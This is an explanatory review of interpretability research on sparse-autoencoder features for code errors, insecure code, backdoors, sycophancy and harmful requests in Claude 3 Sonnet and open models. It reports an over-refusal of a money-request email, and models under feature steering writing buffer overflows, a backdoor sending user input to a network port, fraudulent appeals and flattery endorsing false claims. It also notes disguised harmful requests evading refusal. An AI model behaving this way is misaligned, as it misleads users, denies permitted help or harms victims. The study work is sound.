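The first test was a short Python session. It defined a function to add two numbers, "left" and "right", but the function returned "left + rihgt". The feature fired almost continuously once the misspelt name appeared. The researchers then tried other inputs, because the feature might have been specific to Python or to misspellings.

| Input | Does the feature fire? | Does the program fail? |
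|---|---|---|
| "rihgt" in a Python function | Yes | Yes, when something calls the function |
| "rihgt" in a C function | Yes | Yes, it does not compile |
| "rihgt" in a Scheme function | Yes | Yes, when something calls the function |
| "turn rihgt" in directions written in English | No | There is no program |
| 1 / 0 in Python | Yes | Yes |
| repeat("hello", -1) in Python | Yes | No |

The English example shows that the feature is not a general typo detector, and the division by zero shows that it responds to more than typos in code.

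In the last row, the function "repeat" prints a message *n* times, and the session calls it with *n* set to −1. Templeton and colleagues count this as invalid input, but Python accepts it. A loop over range(-1) runs zero times, so the program prints nothing and raises no error. The feature still fired on this call, which a programmer would find suspicious.

The passages in the SAE's own dataset that activate the feature are just as varied. They include array overflows, attempts to add a string to an integer, writes to a null pointer, assertions that 1 equals 2, and programs that exit with a nonzero code. A nonzero code signals failure to the operating system, but a correct program may exit with one on purpose.

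Templeton and colleagues concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors. They did not claim that it covers all of them, and they suspected that many other features represent other kinds. If the feature does not activate on a program, that is therefore no evidence that the program is free of errors.

### Turning the code error feature up and down

To test whether the feature affects what Sonnet writes, the researchers gave the model the same session with the spelling corrected, so that add(1, 2) should print 3. With the feature clamped at 3 times its maximum, Sonnet instead invented a traceback, the report Python prints when a program fails. It ended in a TypeError for using "+" between two integers, which Python never raises because "+" can add integers. The traceback also referred to a file called add.py, although the code was in an interactive session, not a file.

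They then restored the misspelling and clamped the feature at −5 times its maximum. Sonnet normally predicted a NameError for "rihgt", but under the clamp it answered 3, the result the function would have given without the mistake. When the researchers also added ">>>", Python's marker for a new line of code, to the end of the prompt, Sonnet rewrote the function with "right" spelt correctly and then called it. They describe this last result as "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt.

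These results fit several accounts of what the feature represents. If it represented only the expectation of an error message, turning it down would explain the answer of 3. The rewritten function is harder to explain that way, because Sonnet also changed the faulty name. But this is one fragile example, and Sonnet may simply have written the most likely version of a very common function once nothing marked the earlier version as faulty.

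The feature probably tracks signs that something in the code has gone wrong or is about to, and later layers use it to predict error messages. It does not track failure exactly, because it also activates on the call with −1, which does not fail. Two tests that were not among those published would help to separate errors from their surface signs. One would use a function whose parameter is also named "rihgt", so that the code looks wrong but runs correctly. The other would use a function named "add" that subtracts, so that the code looks tidy and raises no error but gives the wrong answer.

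### The insecure-code feature and the missing byte

The researchers used a linear classifier to find the insecure-code feature, which fires on security vulnerabilities and on images of people bypassing security measures. To test its effect, they asked Sonnet to complete a short C program that copies "Hello, World!" into newly allocated memory.

C stores a piece of text as its characters followed by a zero byte that marks the end. "Hello, World!" has 13 characters, including the comma, the space and the exclamation mark, so it takes up 14 bytes:

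| Byte | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | H | e | l | l | o | , | space | W | o | r | l | d | ! | zero |

strlen counts the characters but not the terminating zero, so it returns 13. strcpy copies the zero too, so it writes 14 bytes. Sonnet normally allocated strlen(str1) + 1 bytes, which is 14, and the copy fitted. With the feature clamped at 5 times its maximum, Sonnet left out the "+ 1" and allocated 13. strcpy then writes the fourteenth byte just past the end of the block, which is a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw in C. That byte may fall in unused padding and have no effect, or it may corrupt whatever the program keeps next to the block.

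The steered program also left out the call to `free`, which releases memory the program no longer needs. This omission hardly matters in a program that ends one line later, but in a server that runs for months it could use up all the memory.

The overflow is stronger evidence than a program full of alarming comments would have been, because the code looks ordinary and the flaw is real. But it is a single completion, and missing "+ 1" mistakes are common in C. As with the forgotten word, the researchers did not compare clamping the feature with steering along an unrelated direction. A larger test would also need to count security flaws separately from ordinary bugs.

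### The backdoor feature

The backdoor feature fires on discussions of backdoors. It also fires on images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (which record what someone types) and jewellery with a USB drive inside. Most of these images have nothing to do with program code, but they all involve a device that secretly collects or carries information.

When the researchers clamped this feature on, Sonnet wrote a program that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it. Sonnet also added helpful comments and used variable names such as "socket_backdoor", which would make the backdoor easy to spot. The program reads like an illustration of what a backdoor is, as one would expect from a feature that fires on people discussing backdoors.

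Auditors most need to catch backdoors disguised as normal code, with no telltale names or comments. Templeton and colleagues do not report whether the feature fires on such backdoors.

### Forecasting wrong code in Gemma 2

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) ran a larger test than the Sonnet features have had. They used the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, and MBPP, a benchmark of 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt contained a problem, three tests and the comment "# Solution:". They counted the model's program as correct if it passed all three tests. They used half of the problems to choose features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the other 40% to test the results.

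The features were read at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so they cannot detect a bug in its program. At most they can predict that the model will get the problem wrong.

After discarding features that fired on more than 2% of a sample of general text, Tahimic and Cheng searched all 26 layers in two ways. For forecasting, they wanted features whose strength differs between problems that the model gets wrong and problems it gets right. They ranked each feature *j* by a t-statistic:

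$$t_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{wrong}} - \mu_j^{\text{right}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(\sigma_j^{\text{wrong}})^2}{N^{\text{wrong}}} + \dfrac{(\sigma_j^{\text{right}})^2}{N^{\text{right}}}}}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's nonzero activations, and *N* is the number of problems in each group. For steering, they wanted features that act more like switches, and ranked them by a separation score:

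$$s_j = p_j^{\text{wrong}} - p_j^{\text{right}}$$

where *p* is the share of problems in the group on which the feature is active at all. Swapping "wrong" and "right" in either formula gives the score for features that favour right code. The best t-statistics were 5.68 for wrong code and 5.09 for right code. With hundreds of thousands of features to choose from, scores of 4 or 5 can turn up by chance, so the results on the held-out problems matter more.

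The wrong-code feature appears to be the better predictor. Tahimic and Cheng compare the features by F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of a feature's predictions that are correct and recall *R* is the share of relevant cases it catches. The wrong-code feature scored 0.821 and the right-code feature scored 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents wrong code as a detectable anomaly and has no corresponding representation of right code, and they suggest using the wrong-code feature to alert developers.

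But the base model solved only 29.9% of the problems. If the test problems were as hard as the whole set, a rule that always predicts "wrong" would have a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.824.

| Forecast | Feature's precision | Feature's recall | Feature's F1 | F1 of always giving this forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Right code | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.460 |

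The incorrect-code feature, which was praised as an error alarm, does no better by this measure than a rule that flags every problem. Its precision and recall imply that it flags about 98% of them. The correct-code feature, which seemed to be the weaker one, does beat its equivalent baseline, a rule that labels all code correct.

Another measure, AUROC, does not depend on how common wrong answers are. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong case scores above a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Both features scored about 0.6, so both contain a little information about whether the model will succeed, and the difference between 0.821 and 0.504 comes mostly from the difficulty of the problems.

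The same caution applies to the features' transfer to the chat version of Gemma 2. That model solved 38.4% of the problems, so always predicting "wrong" would give an F1 of about 0.762, and the wrong-code feature had an F1 of 0.772. Tahimic and Cheng also found that the F1 rose as high as 0.986 when they made the model's sampling more random. But more random sampling usually produces more wrong programs, which alone would raise the score.

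### Steering Gemma 2 towards right code

The steering results are easier to interpret. Tahimic and Cheng added the direction of the best right-code switch, a feature in layer 16, to the residual stream. This fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs. In one case, the model had written a function to count each character in a string, but it returned zero for every character. After steering, the model wrote a working loop.

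The same steering broke 14.66% of the programs that had been correct. For every 1,000 problems, the model starts with about 299 correct programs and 701 incorrect ones, so steering would fix about 28 and break about 44, making the model slightly worse overall.

One proposal is to steer only when the wrong-code feature predicts an error. At the published threshold, however, the feature predicts errors in about 98% of correct programs, so steering could still break them. In the chat model, the same steering fixed 2.93% of the incorrect programs.

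The feature meant to produce wrong code instead made the model repeat the digit 8 at the strength the search selected. That strength was almost ten times the other feature's. A control feature that did not distinguish right from wrong code also ruined the output at that strength.

Tahimic and Cheng also removed the right-code direction permanently by changing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along that direction. This broke 83.6% of the programs that had been right, compared with 19.0% when they removed the control direction. They conclude that the direction is necessary for generating code. The result supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence about correctness, because the damaged model tended to write comments or nothing at all, as one would expect if the direction helps the model start writing code.

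### Bugs in Java functions

A separate group looked for bugs in code that already exists. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used public dictionaries for two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. Their data were three collections of Java functions, each with a buggy version and a patched one:

- Defects4J, with 488 bugs from established open-source projects;
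- GitBug-Java, with 90 bugs from code changes made in 2023;
- a Java version of HumanEval, with 162 bugs that researchers had inserted on purpose.

For each layer, they measured how much each feature's activation differed between the buggy and patched versions, averaged over the training pairs. They kept the features with the largest differences and used them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to separate buggy functions from patched ones. They trained on a random 80% of each collection and tested on the rest.

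The baselines were three fine-tuned language models (GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT) and classifiers based on word frequencies. The best SAE classifiers beat them on all three benchmarks, with F1 scores of 0.89 on GitBug-Java and 0.67 on HumanEval using Gemma 2B, and 0.76 on Defects4J using GPT-2 Small.

These scores are also less impressive than they look. Half of the functions are buggy, so a classifier that labels every function as buggy has an F1 of 0.67, the same as the HumanEval result. The 0.89 comes from the smallest collection, where a fifth of the data is about 36 functions. The remaining functions, about 144, are very few for fine-tuning a language model, so the baselines were probably weak.

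There is also no linear probe on the models' original activations, so it is impossible to tell whether the SAE made the bugs easier to find or whether any classifier with access to those activations would have done as well.

Melo and colleagues also warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns such as token statistics, because SAEs trained on random, untrained networks can yield features that look interpretable too. One of their two worked examples supports this concern, since it is a Gemma feature from layer 0, the model's first layer, where the model has done little of the computation needed to identify what a function does.

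### Dictionaries trained to find vulnerabilities

In 2026, a group at Shandong University changed how the dictionary itself learns. Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that language models do represent security flaws, but that the signal is weak compared with everything else the model represents about a program. In the models they measured, it was clearest in the intermediate layers and faded later. An ordinary SAE may discard such a weak signal because it contributes so little to the reconstruction. They therefore added a third term to the loss:

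$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}$$

The new loss term penalises the network when a linear classifier on its features mislabels a program as safe or vulnerable. This pushes the dictionary towards features that distinguish safe programs from vulnerable ones.

They measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, and which a detector cannot raise by flagging everything. These are the scores for one of their models, CodeLlama-7B, on three collections of code:

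| Detector | BigVul | PrimeVul | PreciseBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.388 | 0.153 | −0.006 |
| SAE trained without labels | 0.626 | 0.179 | 0.071 |
| SAE trained with labels | 0.787 | 0.238 | 0.105 |

This is one of the few comparisons in which SAEs clearly beat a linear probe. Even the version trained without labels did better on all three collections. But the comparison didn't include an ordinary nonlinear classifier of similar size, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from sparse features and how much from a larger, more flexible detector.

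Scores drop steeply from left to right. For PreciseBugs, Shan and colleagues tested only on code dated after January 2023, to simulate undiscovered flaws. The best score any of their models achieved there was 0.118. That detector caught about 70% of the vulnerable samples, but only about a quarter of the samples it flagged were vulnerable, compared with roughly a fifth of all samples. Shan and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the underlying models' knowledge of new kinds of attack. The detectors may also have learned patterns specific to the older datasets.

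About 220 features accounted for 95% of the detector's performance. This does not make them 220 concepts that the language model already had, since the labels helped to shape the dictionary and the group trained a new one for each combination of model and dataset. Their features are closer to the insides of a trained classifier than to Sonnet's insecure-code feature, which came from a dictionary trained without any labels. (A different approach from the same year, *CodeCircuit* (2026), aims to infer whether generated code is right from a graph of how sparse features contribute to the output.)

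### A flaw and its fix

In a stricter test, the detector must distinguish a vulnerable function from its repaired version. The two versions usually share most of their text, so recognizing the general look of risky code helps little. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, applied this test to 68 language models, using the models' written verdicts. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and got only 11% of pairs right, yet it had the highest F1 of the seven commercial and large open models on the main set of pairs. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on vulnerable code also kept flagging functions after they were repaired.

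Linear probes did much better than the written verdicts. In six open models, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that a probe gave the vulnerable version the higher score in 81% to 82% of pairs. Among pairs of equal length, it still did so in 78%, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. So the activations contain information that the models' answers do not show. But the probe mainly responded to code that the repair had added, such as a new check. It therefore detects missing safeguards, which is useful, but it does not necessarily represent the flaw itself.

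In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) traced how Gemma 2 2B classified 472 C and C++ functions as safe or vulnerable. They concluded that the model relies mainly on attention heads that recognise safe patterns, and calls code vulnerable when those heads are inactive. They identified the heads from functions the model had classified correctly, so the account may not hold for its mistakes.

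Flaws of a kind not seen in training are harder still to detect. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on four types of weakness in Python and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. Across five open models, the probes ranked the vulnerable function above its repair in 61% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Sonnet's insecure-code feature has no comparable score, so it is not known whether it would do better.

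A component that detects insecure code well may still be a poor place to intervene. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) trained a probe on each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish safe from vulnerable code. They then switched off the 256 best-scoring heads one at a time and measured how much each one affected the model's preference for safe code. For each of five types of flaw, a head's rank by probe score was almost unrelated to its rank by effect, with correlations between -0.072 and 0.072.

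Yan and Yao also found that pushing the model towards safe code often made its programs work less well. To counter this, they added a second direction, for working code, mostly at different heads. Without using an SAE, they reduced the share of programs with detectable flaws by an average of 26.9 percentage points and raised the share that worked by 7.5 points. They looked for flaws with a standard code analyser, so these figures leave out any it missed. In Sonnet, the insecure-code feature fired on vulnerable code and, when clamped, made the model write it, but Yan and Yao's results suggest that firing on vulnerable code is a poor guide to whether clamping will produce it.

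## Features for flattery and sycophancy

A language model is sycophantic when it tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. Anthropic judges sycophancy in Claude by whether it pushes back, keeps its position when challenged, speaks frankly and praises ideas only as much as they deserve. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier using these criteria found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

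These criteria cover several different behaviours, and a feature that tracks one of them need not track the others.

| Form | Example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Effusive praise | The model calls an ordinary remark a work of genius | How often replies contain exaggerated praise of the user |
| Agreement with a false belief | The user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model agrees | How often the model repeats a claim it would otherwise reject |
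| Giving up a right answer | The user says "I don't think that's right", and the model switches to a wrong answer | The share of correct answers that become wrong |
| Social sycophancy | The model comforts someone who behaved badly, or accepts a one-sided account of a quarrel | How much more often the model does this than people do |

A model may give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, rather than out of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral. It classes agreement with a user's claim as sycophantic if the claim is false and genuine if the claim is true.

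### Three features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues list three features under sycophancy. The first, 34M/19922975, is labeled "empathy / yeah, me too". It fires when one speaker claims to have something in common with another, such as being an orphan, wearing braces or being Jewish. Most of the examples are film dialogue. The speakers don't seem insincere in these passages, so the feature seems to track a common way for honest people to build rapport, which a flatterer might also use.

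The sycophantic praise feature, 1M/847723, is closer to the usual meaning of sycophancy. It fires on a toast to the Emperor Nero, a servant telling his master that his wisdom is unquestionable, and a string of compliments calling a man handsome, elegant and strong. The sarcastic praise feature, 34M/19415708, fires mostly on forum posts, such as one whose writer regrets that such a massive intellect is wasted on the site.

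The last two features are not perfectly distinct. One of the strongest passages for the sincere feature addresses somebody as "your Czarness", which sounds like a joke. None of the printed passages for the three features shows a speaker accepting a false claim or abandoning a correct one.

### "Stop and smell the roses"

To test the praise feature, the researchers gave Sonnet a message from someone who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" and asked what Sonnet thought of it. Sonnet normally replied that the saying was a well-known idiom dating back to at least the 1800s, explained its meaning, and said it was a good one.

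With the feature clamped at 5 times its maximum, Sonnet called the saying brilliant, predicted that it would be remembered as one of the greatest things anyone had ever said, and told the user "You are an unmatched genius". (The version of the paper Templeton and colleagues posted to arXiv prints the number 1M/844723 above this reply. The text and the sample passages in that version, and those on the original web page, all give 1M/847723, so the other number is almost certainly a misprint.)

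The experiment shows that clamping the feature can produce the kind of flattery its label predicts. Like the other clamping experiments, it does not show that the feature causes the flattery Sonnet produces without clamping. Sonnet's normal reply to this prompt was accurate, with no sycophancy to explain.

The steered reply also accepted the false claim that the saying was new. This may have been a by-product of the praise, since it is hard to congratulate someone on inventing a phrase while pointing out that they did not. The reply therefore doesn't establish that the feature also covers agreement with false beliefs. Steering the model's reply to a false claim with nothing in it to admire, such as a wrong sum, would test this.

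### One direction or several

Vennemeyer and colleagues ran this kind of test on other models, without an SAE. They wrote sums and simple factual questions, and independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. They then computed a direction for each behaviour by subtracting average activations, the method that Templeton and colleagues had compared with their SAE features.

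In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions in all layers. The model apparently represents agreement with the user in its early layers and distinguishes sycophantic from genuine agreement only in later ones.

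Pushing the model along the direction for sycophantic agreement mostly did not make it reject true claims. This suggests that the direction is not just one for false statements, which should have had that effect. The table gives the average effect across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction used for steering | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
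| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The separation was weaker on less artificial data. On a set of common misconceptions, steering Qwen towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour. In longer debates, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. But the number of times the model changed sides rose by similar amounts, 0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues also had no realistic benchmark for praise, so the evidence on flattery comes mainly from compliments they inserted themselves.

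Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" with a single vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that this is consistent with these results because a vector computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture, so it can shift several at once.

Sonnet's three features add only weak evidence that sycophancy is more than one concept, because feature splitting can divide a single concept among several features. The steering results are better evidence, and they suggest that turning down a praise feature could leave a model just as willing to agree that 18 − 12 is 5.

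### Detecting sycophancy on new subjects

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested SAE features as sycophancy detectors on topics they had not used to choose the features. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a public dictionary of 65,536 features at layer 19. Their prompts described a person, including their politics, and then asked a multiple-choice question to which that person would probably favour one answer.

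For each prompt, a model wrote a neutral reply and then rewrote it three times to be more and more sycophantic, which gave levels +1 to +3. Three rewrites in the opposite direction gave levels −1 to −3. The researchers kept a feature if its average activation never fell as sycophancy rose:

$$\bar a^{(0)} \le \bar a^{(+1)} \le \bar a^{(+2)} \le \bar a^{(+3)}$$

They also kept features that behaved the same way from level 0 down to level −3. They then trained linear classifiers on the kept features to sort replies into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting. The table shows the percentage each classifier got right on the original kind of prompt and on three new subjects.

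| Detector | Original prompts | Policy outside the US | Office life | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, with examples | 54.8 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 86.8 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 98.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| Support vector machine, all features | 90.0 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| Logistic regression, selected features | 96.7 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Support vector machine, selected features | 98.3 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

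The selected features did well on all three new subjects, which no one has shown for Sonnet's praise feature. Their advantage over using every feature is less certain. Scores on the new subjects differ by multiples of about 1.7 points, which suggests roughly 60 replies per subject, so a gap of 8.3 points would be about five replies. Like the study of Java bugs, this study did not test a linear probe on the model's original activations, so it doesn't show whether an SAE was needed.

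The comparison with Gemini is less informative than it looks. The "neutral" replies leaned sycophantic, with an average score of 6.04 from a Gemini judge on a scale from −10 (extreme rejection) to +10 (extreme sycophancy). A judge that called many of them sycophantic would have been marked wrong, even if it was right about the text. Also, although the subjects were new, the same rewriting procedure produced the replies, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise that procedure's output.

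The procedure sharply increased open flattery, eagerness and positive sentiment across the levels, but it changed subtler attributes less. High accuracy on these replies is therefore better evidence about flattery than about quiet agreement with a mistake.

### Choosing features by their labels

Some of the features Bohacek and colleagues selected have suitable labels, such as one for grandiose claims of power in role-play and one for formal salutations. Another is labelled "List structure markers in German and Russian descriptions of qualities". Either this label is wrong or the feature has little to do with sycophancy. Both are plausible, because automatic labels are often poor and a feature whose four averages fell in random order would still pass the filter about one time in 24. Bohacek and colleagues responded by generating new labels from their own data.

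This is a problem for anyone who finds sycophancy features by searching the labels for that word. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected features by their written explanations and tracked them while three open models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT) reasoned towards an answer. The wider study used about 3,000 questions with correct answers, in subjects like mathematics, and about 3,000 without, such as moral dilemmas. Some prompts hinted that the user favoured a particular answer, and others attributed that answer to a Stanford professor.

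Reasoning usually made the models less likely to adopt the suggested answer. When Qwen had originally been right, it switched to the professor's wrong answer 84% of the time if it had to reply at once, but 21% of the time if it reasoned first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception on the questions with right answers, where reasoning raised its rate under the same conditions from 16% to 25%.

To see when the change happened, Feng and colleagues cut each chain of reasoning into ten parts. At each point they used a tuned lens, a trained translation from a layer's activations to predictions of the next token, to compare two scores:

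$$\Delta L = \text{logit}(\text{original answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{suggested answer})$$

A positive ΔL means the model is leaning towards its original answer. ΔL fell as the reasoning went on in replies that ended in sycophancy, and rose in replies where reasoning corrected an initial lean towards the suggestion. The researchers conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and is not settled when the model reads the prompt. Because they sorted the replies by final answer, the direction of the drift is partly built into the analysis, but the gradual change is still informative.

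The activity of the SAE features broadly followed the same trends. Feng and colleagues rightly call this analysis illustrative and say that it should not count as independent evidence. Searching by label finds features like Sonnet's, which fire on text about courtiers praising an emperor and may have little to do with why a model defers to a professor about a sum. It also misses relevant features that are badly labeled. A fairer method would choose features by their effect on the answers to one set of questions, then measure their activity on another set.

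### Steering compared with simpler methods

Templeton and colleagues found that the praise feature steered Sonnet usefully when a vector computed from one or two examples did not. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, used more examples and combined the two approaches. They began with a contrastive vector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average difference in activations between 50 sycophantic answers and 50 opposite ones. With so few examples, such a vector also picks up accidental differences in punctuation and wording. They therefore corrected it:

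$$\mathbf{v}' = \alpha_1 \mathbf{v} - \alpha_2 \mathbf{v}_{\text{noise}} + \alpha_3 \mathbf{v}_{\text{useful}}$$

Here **v** is the contrastive vector. The noise vector combines the directions of features that were more active on the sycophantic answers but whose labels another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified as irrelevant to sycophancy. The useful vector combines features that were not found from the examples but whose labels resembled those of the relevant ones. Each of the three α values sets the strength of one part.

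The aim was to make the model *more* sycophantic, and the test was 50 open-ended questions.

| Method | Sycophantic answers | Number out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no steering | 2% | 1 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 4% | 2 |
| SAE features chosen by activation alone | 4% | 2 |
| Fine-tuning on the same examples | 10% | 5 |
| Contrastive vector | 20% | 10 |
| Contrastive vector refined with SAE features | 34% | 17 |

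The refined vector did best, but it beat the plain contrastive vector by only seven questions, and Wang and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each behaviour. SAE features alone did barely better than no steering. In this experiment, they were useful for refining a vector obtained in another way.

The prompt in the first row told the model only to be a helpful assistant and didn't ask it to flatter the user. Asking for flattery is the simplest way to get it, and is the method that steering would have to beat.

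Bohacek and colleagues did include a serious prompt when they tested ways to make Llama *less* sycophantic. On 50 scenarios, they scored each reply for three kinds of social sycophancy: validating the user, avoiding clear advice and accepting the user's framing. Setting all their selected features to zero averaged 0.33, where lower is better. One of their two prompts against sycophancy also scored 0.33. Steering with *persona vectors*, which are contrastive directions for character traits, scored 0.43, and contrastive SAE features scored 0.45 or 0.47.

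That makes steering with the selected features as effective as an instruction and possibly more effective than other kinds of steering. But 0.33 was the best score among ten versions of the method, and the worst was 0.48. The published comparison also omits the unsteered model's average, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much any of them helped.

### Features for having someone to please

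Features that don't represent flattery can still affect it. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) suspected that chat models become sycophantic partly because training teaches them to address somebody and satisfy that person. They looked for features that track the presence of an addressee, using pairs of prompts with the same content. In some pairs, one prompt instructed the model to respond to what the user says and the other instructed it to continue a text. Other pairs varied the chat format, or whether an opinion was the user's or a friend's.

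For each kind of cue, the researchers kept the feature whose activity rose most when the cue was present and the one whose activity fell most. To check these choices, they removed each feature's direction from everything the model writes to the residual stream. In most cases, this made the model worse at identifying who was speaking to whom in a four-person conversation.

They then steered chat models by adding these directions. The table shows the results for the features found with the "respond" and "continue" prompts. The first measure is how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it. The second uses posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a forum where people describe their disputes, and covers only posts whose writer human readers had judged to be in the wrong. It measures how much more often the model validated these writers than people did.

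| Steering | Gemma 2 9B, answers given up | Gemma 2 9B, excess validation | Llama 3.1 8B, answers given up | Llama 3.1 8B, excess validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50 points | 72% | 50 points |
| Towards an addressee | 85% | 81 points | 75% | 62 points |
| Away from an addressee | 74% | 41 points | 67% | 25 points |

Across all the features and measures, 112 of 120 comparisons on the chat models showed a significant change in the expected direction, compared with only 4 of 64 on the base models they were built from. Random features at the same strength had no such effect, which is a better control than the roses experiment had. The effects also extend beyond praise to giving up correct answers. The push that produced the largest effect, raising Gemma's validation to 81 points, also lowered its accuracy on the original questions from 71.5% to 66.6%.

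These experiments steered the model away from an addressee by adding a feature associated with text continuation. They did not ablate the addressee feature, so they don't show how much it contributes to ordinary sycophancy.

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues looked for a sycophancy feature directly. They rewrote the questions and forum posts so that each had two possible answers. They used half of the data to find the feature in each layer that best separated sycophantic answers from others. On another 30%, they ablated these features and chose the layer where this reduced sycophancy in both the base and the chat model. On the remaining 20%, they ablated the addressee feature and measured what share of the sycophancy feature's activity disappeared.

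In the Llama chat model, nearly all of it disappeared on both the forum posts and the questions. In the Gemma chat model, 74% disappeared on the forum posts, but the sycophancy feature became 11% more active on the questions.

The models' behaviour did not match these figures well. On the questions, steering towards an addressee raised the Gemma chat model's agreement with wrong answers by 36 percentage points, although ablating the addressee feature had not reduced the activation of its sycophancy feature. In Llama, where ablation had almost eliminated the sycophancy feature's activation, the same kind of steering raised agreement by only 0.4 points. So even a feature chosen for its effect on sycophancy may not be the main reason the model agrees with a wrong answer.

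## Features for dangerous content and harmful requests

The dictionaries trained on Sonnet also contain features for criminal and dangerous content. Companies that run chatbots want to detect requests for such content, and researchers have compiled large public collections of harmful requests for testing detectors. These collections make it easier to find out whether SAE features detect anything better than a linear probe does than it was with flattery.

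### Biological weapons and scam emails

Feature 34M/25499719 fires on text about biological weapons. The passages Templeton and colleagues print for it discuss why someone might choose biological agents as weapons, the possibility of altering them to cause more disease, and the effectiveness of anthrax. They read like general discussion, and none is a request for instructions.

The only clamping experiment they describe for this family used the scam email feature, 34M/15460472. They asked Sonnet to write an email asking someone to send the user money. Sonnet normally refused, saying such an email could be fraudulent. When they clamped the feature at 10 times its maximum, Sonnet wrote an urgent appeal for a million dollars, citing unspecified difficulties and promising to repay the money with interest.

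The original request was not clearly harmful, since people often ask friends and relatives for money, so Sonnet's refusal looks like over-refusal. Clamping the feature made Sonnet comply, but it also made Sonnet turn an ambiguous request into a fraudulent one. Like the other clamping experiments, this one does not show what the feature does at its natural strength. If the feature contributed to the refusal, turning it down on the same prompt should have made Sonnet more willing to write an ordinary email.

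### Topic, intent and refusal

A feature labelled "biological weapons" might track a dangerous topic, a user's intent to do harm, or the model's refusal. These often, but not always, occur together.

| Message | Dangerous topic? | Harmful intent? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A historian asks when armies first used anthrax | Yes | No | An answer |
| Someone asks openly for help with making a weapon | Yes | Yes | A refusal |
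| Someone makes the same request in a disguise that works | Yes | Yes | An answer |
| Someone asks how many words a harmful request contains | Yes | No | An answer, or a mistaken refusal |
| Someone asks Sonnet for an email requesting money | No | Unclear | A refusal |

Judging by its published passages, Sonnet's biological weapons feature responds to the topic, so an alarm based on it would probably go off for the historian. An alarm based on the model's decision to refuse would miss the disguised request, which a company most needs to catch because the model is about to answer it.

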